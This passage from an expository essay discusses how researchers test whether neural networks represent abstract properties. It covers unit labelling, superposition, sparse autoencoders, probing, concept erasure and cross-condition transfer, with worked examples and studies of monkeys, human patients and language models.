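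What a network learns to detect also depends on its training. Bau and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in a network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs, probably because its input contained no colour.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) is sceptical of the whole approach. Even in the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the cutoff for any label, and only about a quarter of the labels match any unit. It also objects that a match does not show what the unit does in the network, such as whether removing it would affect how the network handles that property. Testing this takes a separate experiment. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* removed units from its scene classifier and found that a few of them were important for classifying scenes.

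### Red things and apples

In one case, the calculation labelled a unit "crosswalk", while human annotators called it "horizontal lines". Both labels fit the pictures, because a pedestrian crossing consists of parallel lines. This ambiguity is the main weakness of naming a unit from the inputs that activate it, and it gets worse the more strongly two properties are correlated.

Suppose a collection contains 100 red apples, 10 red cars and 10 green apples. One unit responds to everything red and another to every apple. Each responds to 110 of the 120 objects, including all 100 red apples, so only the red cars and green apples distinguish the two units. If a researcher looked at 16 objects picked at random from those that activate the red unit, the chance that all 16 were red apples would be about 19%. If overlap is measured in objects instead of pixels, the red unit's overlap with the label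 "apple" is 100/120, or 0.83, about twenty times the cutoff in Network Dissection. A third unit that responds only to red apples would be even harder to identify, since it differs from the red unit on only the 10 cars and from the apple unit on only the 10 green apples.

One remedy is to count how often a unit fails to respond when it should and how often it responds when it shouldn't. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) applied such measures to units in several networks, including a few units that Network Dissection had rated as highly selective. One of the measures is informedness, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. As an apple detector, the red unit has a hit rate of 100/110. Its false-alarm rate is 10/10, because all the non-apples in the collection are red. Its informedness is therefore −0.09, which correctly indicates that it is not an apple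 detector.

But suppose the collection also includes 990 grey stones. The red unit does not respond to them, so its false-alarm rate drops to 10/1,000 and its informedness rises to 0.90. The unit now looks like an excellent apple detector, although it has not changed. A better formula does not prevent this mistake when few of the objects in the collection would expose it.

Equal numbers of red apples, green apples, red cars and green cars make it possible to tell the three units apart. On these inputs, the red unit has an informedness of 1 for "red" and 0 for "apple", the apple unit has 0 for "red" and 1 for "apple", and the unit for red apples has 0.5 for both. Testing selectivity for a property therefore requires *matched contrasts*, meaning inputs that differ in that property while the other properties stay the same or balance out. Ordinary photo collections rarely provide them.

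### Why neurons often respond to several things

Researchers have also looked for neurons that respond to a single thing, which neuroscientists call "grandmother cells". *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looks for them in a network that makes predictions from tables of data, using hospital records and categories of diagnosis. A selectivity score of 1 would mean that a neuron was associated with one category and no other. Most neurons were not selective for any category, and the most selective one scored 0.73. That score may overstate its selectivity, because scores tend to be higher when the list of categories is short.

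Many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A common explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another, but the interference does little harm if few of the properties are present at once. Three properties in two neurons are enough to see how this works. Give them the directions

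$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

which are 120° apart. If only the first property is present, a linear readout along each direction gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the first two are present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readouts give 0.5, 0.5 and −1. A threshold of 0.25 identifies the right properties in both cases. With all three present, however, the directions cancel to (0, 0), and the result is the same as if none were.

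A later layer can read these properties whenever no more than two occur together. Inspecting the neurons one at a time would still suggest that their own layer had mixed the properties, as it would for the code that spread colour and shape over both neurons. A neuron with several meanings is therefore evidence that the neuron is the wrong part of the representation to examine, not evidence against abstraction.

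Bricken and colleagues point out that superposition can't be the whole explanation for neurons with several meanings. Suppose a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and must predict which of four equally common symbols comes next. If the neuron turns on only when the answer is A, the network has to guess among the other three whenever the neuron is off, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two symbols, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The neuron with two meanings gives the lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition. The researchers also tried to prevent superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time, but the neurons were still not easy to interpret.

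### Sparse autoencoders

If the properties lie along directions that don't match the neurons, researchers need another way to find them. The most popular is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, $f_1(x), f_2(x)$ and so on, most of which should be zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ as a weighted sum of directions:

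$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Together, the directions $d_i$ form a dictionary, and the number $f_i(x)$ is the activation of element $i$. The version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used has the loss function

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\| \,\Big]$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding $x$. The second penalizes the total activation of the elements, which pushes most activations to zero. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, training could shrink the penalty just by making every activation tiny and every direction long.

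Nothing in this loss mentions colour, shape or any other property. The hope is that the cheapest way to rebuild the activations is also the one that uses the network's own directions. (A theorem about unsupervised separation gives a general reason for doubting such hopes.)

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 elements on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 elements in detail. They argued that the typical element was interpretable, and some elements responded to a clearly defined kind of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. They left open whether networks are really composed of such features or the features are just a convenient description.

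Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million elements. On average, fewer than 300 elements were active for each token (a word or piece of a word), and together these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One element responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including pictures of it, although the dictionary had been trained only on text. Another responded to transport infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes, and another to popular tourist attractions such as the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel.

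These dictionary elements look more like abstraction than the object detectors in image networks do. A bridge can be both infrastructure and an attraction, and the dictionary has an element for each. But the elements stand for broad topics rather than simple qualities such as colour and texture, for which the counts from image networks are more informative.

Templeton and colleagues asked another language model, Claude 3 Opus, to judge about 1,000 examples of text that activated each of these elements. It rated the strong activations as fitting the proposed description very well and the weak ones as often fitting less well. The researchers had more difficulty measuring the converse, how reliably an element activates when its property is present. This gap is serious because an element can pass their test under a description that is too broad. In the collection of apples and cars, an element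 for red apples would pass as "red", since everything that activates it is red, even though it does not activate for red cars.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Elements that miss some of the cases they seem to cover are common, and the sparsity penalty encourages them. In *feature splitting*, several specific elements replace one general element, for example "red apple" and "red car" in place of "red". The usual test uses a probe limited to a fixed number of elements. As *Tree SAE* (2026) describes it, researchers find the best single element for a property and then check whether adding another raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines precision, the share of responses that are correct, with recall, the share of cases found.) As a detector of red things in the collection of 120, the element for red apples has a precision of 1 and a recall of 100/110, which gives an F1 of 0.95.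 Adding the element for red cars raises the F1 to 1, so this counts as a split.

Splitting can turn a representation that separates properties into a list of objects. Suppose a layer encodes ten colours and ten shapes along 20 directions of length 1, all at right angles, and represents each object as the sum of one colour and one shape. With a dictionary of 20 elements, one for each property, every object activates two elements at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. With a dictionary of 100 elements, one for each combination of colour and shape, every object activates a single element at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, so training favours the larger one because its penalty is lower. The larger dictionary has no element for red, so anyone who saw only that dictionary might wrongly conclude that the network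 had not separated colour from shape.

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. A general dictionary element fails to activate on some cases it should cover because a more specific element activates in its place. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *A is for Absorption* using the first letters of words, which are easy to check, so misses can be counted as easily as false alarms. They trained linear probes to read the first letter from a language model's activations and compared the probes with the dictionary elements that seemed to track each letter. The elements varied widely in precision and recall, and no dictionary matched the probes. In a case study, the element for a letter failed to activate on a word that began with that letter. A different element carried the information about the letter, and the model used it.

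An example with two directions shows why this happens. Let $g$ stand for "starts with S" and $s$ for whatever else is particular to the word "snake", both of length 1 and at right angles. Other words that start with S have the activation $g$, and "snake" has $g + s$. A dictionary with the elements $g$ and $s$ incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$ for "snake". If we replace $s$ with a combined element, $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$, that element alone can reconstruct "snake" for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$, provided that $g$ is inactive. The element $g$ still activates on every other word that starts with S. A researcher who looked at its top inputs would reasonably call it "starts with S" and would have no reason to suspect that it is inactive on "snake".

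The same saving is possible whenever one property implies another, as red implies coloured and being in France implies being in Europe. Locke's series from man to animal to living thing consists entirely of such pairs, so absorption affects the same general ideas that theories of abstraction try to explain. Chanin and colleagues found that adjusting the autoencoder's settings reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

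### Unstable dictionaries and random controls

A dictionary element should reveal something about the network, not just about one attempt to describe it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, cite several studies in which the results depended heavily on the settings and the random starting point. Paulo and Belrose found, as their title states, that *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. If one run produces an element for red and the next does not, the element is weak evidence that the network has a feature for red.

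Korznikov and colleagues also used artificial activations to show that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well without recovering most of the directions that produced them. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and created each activation by adding up about 20 of them. Then they trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 dictionary elements. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as they do in real networks, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mostly the most frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of elements to be active, recovered 43%.

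They next tested whether the usual scores could be used to identify a bad dictionary. For a real language model, they compared normal dictionaries with ones whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 on interpretability, and the normal ones scored 0.90. When a single element was used to predict a property such as sentiment, the restricted dictionaries scored 0.69 and the normal ones 0.72. The two kinds also scored about the same on a test of intervention.

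This comparison is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than it first appears, because the restricted directions could still learn a good deal. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which leaves room for a learned component of length 0.6. In the model's 2,304-dimensional activation space, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given target, so a restricted element could move much closer to a property than chance would put it. When the directions could not move at all, one of the designs explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for its normal version. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

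Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They replaced the trained weights of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. Another language model wrote a description of each dictionary element from examples, and used the description to judge which words in other examples activated it. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones.

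A random network has not learned to abstract anything. One likely reason for the result is that the word "red" still enters such a network as the same vector each time. Later layers scramble the vector consistently, so a dictionary can find an element that responds to that word, and "responds to the word *red*" accurately describes that element. Heap and colleagues confirmed that this consistency matters with a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, which lowered the scores almost to chance.

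Bricken and colleagues earlier found that interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The two findings are compatible, since Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap between trained and random models when the models were smaller.

### Measures of abstractness and better dictionaries

One reply is to measure how abstract an element is as well as how easy it is to describe. Heap and colleagues used the entropy of an element's activation over different tokens:

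$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w$$

where $p_w$ is the share of its total activation that falls on token $w$. An element that responds only to "red" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to "red", "crimson", "scarlet" and "ruby" has an entropy of 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. This is better evidence of learned abstraction than any of the interpretability scores, but it is one-sided. An element that responded equally to "red", "Tuesday", "seven" and "of" would also have an entropy of 2 bits, and the control with random vectors had high entropy throughout. Low entropy suggests that an element follows a word rather than a property, while high entropy doesn't show that the words have a property in common.

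Another reply is to build better dictionaries. *Tree SAE* arranges the elements in a hierarchy, so that a general element and a more specific one can coexist. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces single directions with multidimensional subspaces, and extends the absorption test from first letters to families of concepts. Common tests now make progress easier to judge. For example, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) changed the absorption score so that it also works in late layers. The original score worked only in early and middle layers because it required researchers to remove an element and observe how the model's spelling changed.

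The strongest recent claims come from *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tested a design whose elements can take negative as well as positive values, so a single element could in principle stand for red at one end and blue at the other. The paper scored the design on stability and on fidelity, which measures how well it rebuilds the activations. Across eight combinations of model and data, including two image generators, the design had the highest average on both measures, and its stability was above 98 out of 100 in all eight.

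"Stability" here means that the elements remain distinguishable from one another. A dictionary can score high even if a second training run would find different elements, so the objection about unstable dictionaries still applies. The elements may also be the wrong ones. On one language model, Hu and colleagues measured a stability of 39 for the TopK design and 98 for a rival, JumpReLU. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and JumpReLU at most 9%. The two results rank the designs in opposite orders, though they don't contradict each other because the data differ.

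### The strong feature hypothesis

Much of this research assumes that everything a network computes with is a direction in its activations, and that each direction has a meaning a person could state on its own. Critics call this the *strong feature hypothesis*. If it is true, a large enough dictionary would completely describe the network. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that many directions correspond to recognisable properties, and a search for such directions can't reveal how much of the network works in some other way.

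One objection is that the meaning of a feature may depend on its role in the network's computation. For example, a network that adds numbers digit by digit might have one unit that holds the carry. The unit would be active for 27 + 15 and 38 + 44 but not for 21 + 15. Someone who looked only at the sums that activate it could easily miss the pattern, but would recognize it immediately if they knew how the network adds.

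A second objection is that a network can follow a rule that none of its activations represent. The small readout that learned to give 1 for squares and −1 for circles had the weights (½, −½). The rule that squares count as 1 lies in those weights and not in any activation, so a dictionary trained on activations would miss it. This matters especially for selecting, because the weights alone may determine whether a network uses shape or colour.

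Lists of features also omit how the features fit together, as with a red cube and a blue sphere. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that if a representation is a plain sum of one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same representation. A dictionary could avoid this with separate elements for cats as subject and cats as object, but it would need one for every pairing of a word with a role. McCoy and colleagues found that a formula that combines a vector for the word with a vector for its role closely approximates the representations in seven language models. When they fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. That would be surprising if the networks stored a separate feature for each pairing.

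Dictionaries are still useful for generating hypotheses about a network, and an element that passes a test on matched contrasts is real evidence of a feature. Failing to find such an element is much weaker evidence that the feature is absent. Hu and colleagues compared their dictionary elements with a database in which experts had broken down the meanings of words into basic components. A few components matched a single element, but more often a component was spread across several elements from different layers. A search for a single matching element would miss such a property, even though a classifier with access to all the activations might detect it easily.

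## Decoding a property and testing whether it transfers

A probe uses all the activations in a layer at once, so it can detect a property that no single neuron or dictionary element tracks. Researchers train it on the representations of labelled inputs, without changing the network, and then measure the probe's accuracy on held-out inputs.

High accuracy means that a linear readout can recover the labels from that layer. It does not establish that the network represents the property, because the probe may have learned the property from its own training examples or may be detecting something that usually accompanies the property. Even if neither is true, the network may not use the information.

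### What a successful probe may be reading

A probe could learn a property itself instead of finding it already represented. For example, a large enough classifier trained on raw pixels can learn to recognise cats, but this doesn't show that pixels represent cats. Linear probes are used mainly because they can learn much less on their own, but they can still memorise. If a layer has one neuron per object, a linear probe can learn any labelling of the objects, even an arbitrary one.

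*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed testing whether a probe is memorising by training it on a *control task* with random labels. For parts of speech, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. The network was not trained to predict these tags, so a probe that predicts them well is presumably memorising them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a selectivity of 40.8 percentage points for a linear probe and 24.4 for a probe with a hidden layer.

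Hidden layers also change the mistakes that probes make. Hewitt and Liang compared ten probes that had a hidden layer with ten that didn't, and those with a hidden layer more often mistook singular names ending in -s, such as "Texas", for plural ones. They suspect that such a probe detects separately that a word is a name and that it looks plural, then combines the two. If so, the probe makes a distinction that the network may not make in that form.

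In *Probing via Prompting*, control tasks ranked the probes in the opposite order from the other tests. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain random labels. The tags are random, but each one depends only on the word, which the representation usually does contain. For example, the four objects can be divided into two pairs in three ways: by colour, by shape, or with the red square and the blue circle in one pair. A linear probe can learn all three divisions from the code with one neuron per object, but only the first two from the code with one neuron per property. The same kind of probe therefore looks less selective on a layer that uses the first code. Selectivity is safest for comparing similar probes on a single layer.

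Control tasks, which train a probe on random labels, don't show whether a probe is reading the intended property or one correlated with it. If a researcher trains and tests a shape probe only on red squares and blue circles, the probe can score 100% by reading colour.

Photographs have the same problem, because things of one category tend to have similar shapes. Zeman and colleagues (abstract, *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, 2019) therefore used two sets of pictures in which shape and category vary independently. They compared several image classifiers' representations with people's ratings of shape and category. The first layer usually reflected shape, and category became detectable only in the last few layers, where the networks represented it independently of shape.

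### Erasing what the probe reads

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers can erase it and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues called this *amnesic probing* in 2021. They trained a linear probe on the representations in BERT, a language model, and removed the probe's direction, so that its weighted sum became the same for every input. They repeated this on what was left, training a new probe each time, until linear probes could no longer find the property. They then had BERT predict missing words from the altered representations, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. How well a probe could read a property was a poor predictor of how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

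A later method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, does the erasing in one step. It relies on a simple condition. No linear probe can achieve a lower squared error than a constant guess exactly when the average representation is the same with and without the property:

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{square}] = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{circle}]$$

LEACE makes the smallest change to the representations, in mean squared distance, that makes the average for each class equal. In the code with one neuron for colour and one for shape, the averages are (0, 1) for squares and (0, −1) for circles. Setting the second neuron to zero makes them equal and leaves colour unchanged. If the network can then no longer answer "what shape?" but can still answer "what colour?", it was using that neuron for shape and not for colour. This is some evidence of selecting,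 which a probe alone cannot provide.

The result is harder to interpret if the properties are correlated. If most squares are red, colour itself predicts shape, so LEACE has to remove some of the colour in order to hide the shape from linear probes. A change in the network's answers could then be due to the missing colour. (Interchange interventions, which swap in a value from another input instead of erasing it, allow a more precise test.)

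### Training on red objects and testing on blue ones

Shape can be linearly readable even when its direction differs between red and blue objects, as in the code with one neuron per object. A probe trained on all four objects may not reveal this difference, because a single set of weights can work for both colours.

*Cross-condition transfer* tests for this directly by training the probe for shape on red objects only and measuring its accuracy on blue ones. Colour never varies during training, so the probe cannot use it as a stand-in for shape. The *parallelism score* is the cosine of the angle between the circle-to-square direction for red objects and the one for blue objects.

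A small family of codes shows how the two scores behave. Let $s$ be 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let $c$ be 1 for red and −1 for blue. Represent each object by three activations:

$$x(s, c) = (s,\ c,\ k\,s\,c)$$

The first activation carries shape and the second carries colour. The third depends on the combination, and $k$ sets its strength. The step from circle to square is

$$(2,\ 0,\ 2k) \ \text{ for red objects}, \qquad (2,\ 0,\ -2k) \ \text{ for blue objects}$$

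and the cosine of the angle between the two is

$$\frac{4 - 4k^2}{4 + 4k^2} = \frac{1-k^2}{1+k^2}$$

A probe built from the difference between the average red square and the average red circle has weights proportional to $(1, 0, k)$ and a threshold of zero. Its output is $s(1+k^2)$ for red objects and $s(1-k^2)$ for blue ones. At $k = 0$, it works equally well for both colours. At $k = 1$, its output is zero for every blue object, so it can't distinguish blue squares from blue circles. When $k > 1$, it classifies blue squares as circles and blue circles as squares.

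Real activations vary from one input to the next, so the percentages below assume that each activation has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. All the probes use differences between averages.

| $k$ | Cosine | Trained on red, tested on red | Trained on red, tested on blue | Trained and tested on all four | Reading "red square or blue circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 50% |
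| 0.5 | 0.6 | 99% | 91% | 98% | 84% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | −0.6 | 100% | 0% | 98% | 100% |

A probe trained on all four objects is right 98% of the time for every value of $k$, so ordinary decoding cannot distinguish these codes. At $k = 1$, shape is easy to read within each colour, but learning to read it from red objects doesn't help with blue ones. The four objects are then equally far apart, as they are in the code with one neuron per object, so the two codes are the same up to a shift, a rotation and a change of scale.

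In the row for $k = 0.5$, shape still transfers quite well, and a linear readout can also pick out "red square or blue circle", which is impossible at $k = 0$. A layer can therefore respond to particular combinations of color and shape with only a small loss of transfer.

Parallel directions don't guarantee transfer. Suppose the activations are (2, 1) for a red square, (0, 1) for a red circle, (0, −1) for a blue square and (−2, −1) for a blue circle. The step from circle to square is (2, 0) for both colours, so the cosine between the two steps is 1. A probe trained on red objects puts its threshold at 1 on the first activation, halfway between 0 and 2. Both blue objects fall below 1, so the probe classifies both as circles and its accuracy on blue objects is 50%. The threshold fails to transfer because colour also shifts the first activation, which is a good reason to report transfer accuracy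 as well as the cosine.

The code with three activations also shows how erasure can be incomplete. At $k = 1$, erasing shape means setting the first activation to zero. The other two activations are (1, 1) for the red square, (1, −1) for the red circle, (−1, −1) for the blue square and (−1, 1) for the blue circle. The squares now have the same average as the circles, which is all that LEACE requires. But the product of these two activations is 1 for every square and −1 for every circle, and a later layer could compute it. So a network may still be using a property even if erasing it linearly leaves the behaviour unchanged.

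### Monkeys switching between two sets of rules

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) applied both scores to recordings from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four familiar pictures. It had to release a button for two of them and keep holding it for the other two, and correct responses to two of the four earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every picture reversed without warning, and later reversed back. Each set of rules is a *context*. On the trials the researchers analysed, nothing on the screen showed which context applied.

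The monkeys usually got the first picture after a switch wrong. They then did better than chance on the other pictures, which they had not yet seen under the new rules. They must have treated the first error as a sign that all the rules had changed, instead of relearning the pictures one at a time.

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus and, in the frontal lobe, 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex and 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these divisions correspond to context, action (release or hold) and value (whether a correct response earns a reward). For each division, the researchers trained a linear probe on three conditions from each group, tested it on the two left over, and averaged the results over all possible choices of training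 conditions. They counted a property as abstract if the probe did significantly better than it would if the conditions were placed at random in the space of neural activity.

The first analysis covered the moments just before a new picture appeared, when the neurons could carry information only about the previous trial. Probes trained in the ordinary way could read most of the 35 divisions in all three areas, but very few divisions transferred. Context and value transferred in every area, and action transferred in the two frontal areas. In the hippocampus, a probe could read action, but action did not transfer.

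Decoding and transfer results differed most clearly for context. In the anterior cingulate cortex before the picture appeared, decoding accuracy was about 0.9 and transfer about 0.8. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after the picture appeared, decoding accuracy was also about 0.9 but transfer was at chance, a difference between the two areas that an ordinary probe alone would have missed.

These results are evidence that the neurons separated abstract properties from other information without discarding that information. In their abstract for the 2019 meeting, Bernardi and colleagues point out that neurons which discard everything specific to the examples can represent only one abstract property. Here, at least two properties transferred at the same time in every area. The neurons also carried much more information than those properties, as measured by *shattering dimensionality*, the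 average decoding accuracy over all 35 divisions. A code that carried only context could score at most 0.63, because a probe using only the context gets 100% on one division, 75% on 16 and 50% on 18. The three areas scored 0.70 to 0.75 before the picture appeared and 0.88 or 0.89 afterwards.

The properties were also not perfectly separate. Bernardi and colleagues simulated codes that contained only one direction each for context, value and action, with strengths set to match the transfer they had measured. The real recordings had a higher shattering dimensionality than any of the simulated codes. The codes in these brain areas were therefore both abstract and high-dimensional, more like the small code above with $k = 0.5$ than with $k = 0$.

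The link with behaviour is weaker. When the monkeys made mistakes, the transfer of context fell significantly, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Ordinary decoding of context fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same areas, but these drops were not significant. This difference suggests that the monkeys relied on the arrangement of the code and not just on its content, but the data can't show that transfer fell more than decoding. In the two frontal areas decoding fell almost as much as transfer, and the decoding estimates were about three times as uncertain.

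### Human patients

Courellis (2025) notes in *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* that codes that discard everything but one property are rare in the brain. He and his colleagues gave a version of the monkeys' task to 17 epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in their brains for clinical reasons. The patients pressed left or right for each of four images and earned 25¢ or 5¢ for each correct response. The rules reversed every 15 to 32 trials. The researchers kept 36 sessions, with 2,694 neurons from six areas. They classed a session as showing inference if the patient did better than chance on the first new image after the error that revealed a reversal.

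Single neurons were hard to interpret, since about 26% responded only to combinations of context, response and outcome, while 17% responded only to individual properties. Populations of neurons showed a clearer pattern. Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) report in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* that only the hippocampus encoded several properties in an abstract format at once, and only after the patients had learned to make the inference. Some patients worked out the reversals themselves, and others began to make the inference after the researchers explained the task between sessions, but the arrangement in the hippocampus was similar in both cases.

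This is better evidence than the monkeys' errors because the format appeared along with the ability, but it is still a correlation. It also doesn't match the monkey results, in which the two frontal areas had an abstract code for context as well. The difference probably isn't due to a lack of neurons, since 889 were recorded in the patients' amygdala and only 494 in their hippocampus. It may have contributed that the monkeys had practised until they were fully proficient, whereas the patients learned new images in every session. Both studies also pooled neurons recorded at different times (and, for the patients, in different people), so they describe the arrangement in a composite population rather than in any one brain.

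Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, tested transfer on a continuous property, position. Their 21 participants used a joystick to chase prey around a screen while electrodes recorded 726 hippocampal neurons. Many neurons tracked the positions of several agents, but the population encoded each agent's position along largely different directions. The ten directions that captured 70.7% of the variation in the map of the participant's own position captured only 12.4% of the variation in the map of the prey's position. Even so, decoders trained on the position of one agent transferred to others.

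This transfer must depend on some overlap between the maps or some realignment, since the small code gave no transfer at a cosine of zero. The maps were only roughly at right angles, and a simple linear transformation could partly predict one from another. If the decoder needs realigning first, the property has the same internal layout for each agent but no common direction, which is a looser kind of abstraction than a shared direction for shape.

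### The same scores in artificial networks

Artificial networks are easier to study in this way because researchers can record every unit at once and choose what the network learns. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. There are 35 ways to divide these digits into two groups of four, and a linear probe could read all of them from the last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 0.96. Only the two divisions that the network had learned to report transferred significantly to digits left out of the probe's training. For example, a probe trained to separate odd from even on the digits from 1 to 6 might still tell 7 from 8. This network too kept the other distinctions while it arranged the two useful ones in an abstract format.

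The labels in that experiment specified which properties mattered. A second network learned a simulated version of the monkeys' task from rewards alone. In a considerable fraction of training runs, context became abstract in the network's last layer, although neither its inputs nor its outputs explicitly represented context.

A network's earlier training also affects the result. Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, used 64 tasks, each combining one of four logical rules, one of four sensory rules and one of four motor rules. Small networks that first practised single rules had higher parallelism scores than networks that didn't. Before any training on the full tasks, they got 31.5% right, compared with 23.3% for networks with no practice and 25% for guessing. Practice on pairs of rules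 raised parallelism further. In brain scans of people doing the same tasks, the regions with significant parallelism averaged only 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logical rules and 0.29 for motor rules. One should not expect scores near 1 from a brain, at least with measurements this noisy.

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, adapted the monkeys' task for language models. They replaced the pictures with invented words such as "baf" and "teq", gave the model a written record of all earlier words, responses and payments, and had it choose left or right. They took representations from open 2024 models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, at the last position before the response. Like Courellis and colleagues, they separated sessions with inference from sessions without it. In sessions with inference, the models' accuracy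 recovered to about 80% immediately after the first error, compared with over 90% for people.

| Property and type of session | Decoding | Transfer | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which word, no inference | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.954 |
| Which word, inference | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.966 |
| Context, no inference | 0.788 | 0.754 | 0.407 |
| Context, inference | 0.862 | 0.850 | 0.495 |

Even an untrained network might score well on a word it has just received, so the figures for words are less informative than those for context, which the text never states. The figures for context rise on all three measures when the model makes the inference, most clearly in the later layers. This doesn't single out abstraction as the cause, because context also became easier to decode. Larger models made the inference more often and also encoded context more strongly, so differences between models could explain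 some of the difference between sessions.

One of their results shows why successful transfer isn't enough to conclude that a model uses a property. Even in the sessions without inference, the decoding and transfer scores for context were both about 0.90 before the next word arrived. The models thus had an abstract code for context, though their responses gave no sign that they were using it to infer the new rules.

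Zeng and Wang also trained the models on records of the task, using ordinary language-model training. This raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 76.1%, and context transfer from 0.591 to 0.666. In a separate experiment, they trained the models only to make the directions for context, response and outcome more parallel, which raised the share of sessions with inference to 43.2%. Applying this constraint to the later layers raised accuracy on the first inference trial by 0.206, compared with a non-significant 0.048 for the early layers.

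This is the strongest evidence so far that an abstract format helps a network to generalise. But computing the constraint requires knowing which trials belong to which context, so the training that made the directions parallel also gave the models information about the hidden rules. A useful control would use the same labels to train for non-parallel directions. If that also improved inference, the labels would explain the improvement.

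Researchers have begun to measure transfer for properties much harder to define than an invented rule. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether probes generalise from one ethical framework to another. In two models with at least 70 billion parameters, generalisation was best about 65% of the way through the network, but the tests covered only four depths, so the true peak could be some way from there. The paper also proposes that, past a certain depth, transformers cannot maximise both discrimination within a framework and generalisation across frameworks. This may be true of the models it tested, but it would need more support as a general law, because a trade-off can be mild, as the code with $k = 0.5$ shows.

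### New to the probe, but not to the network

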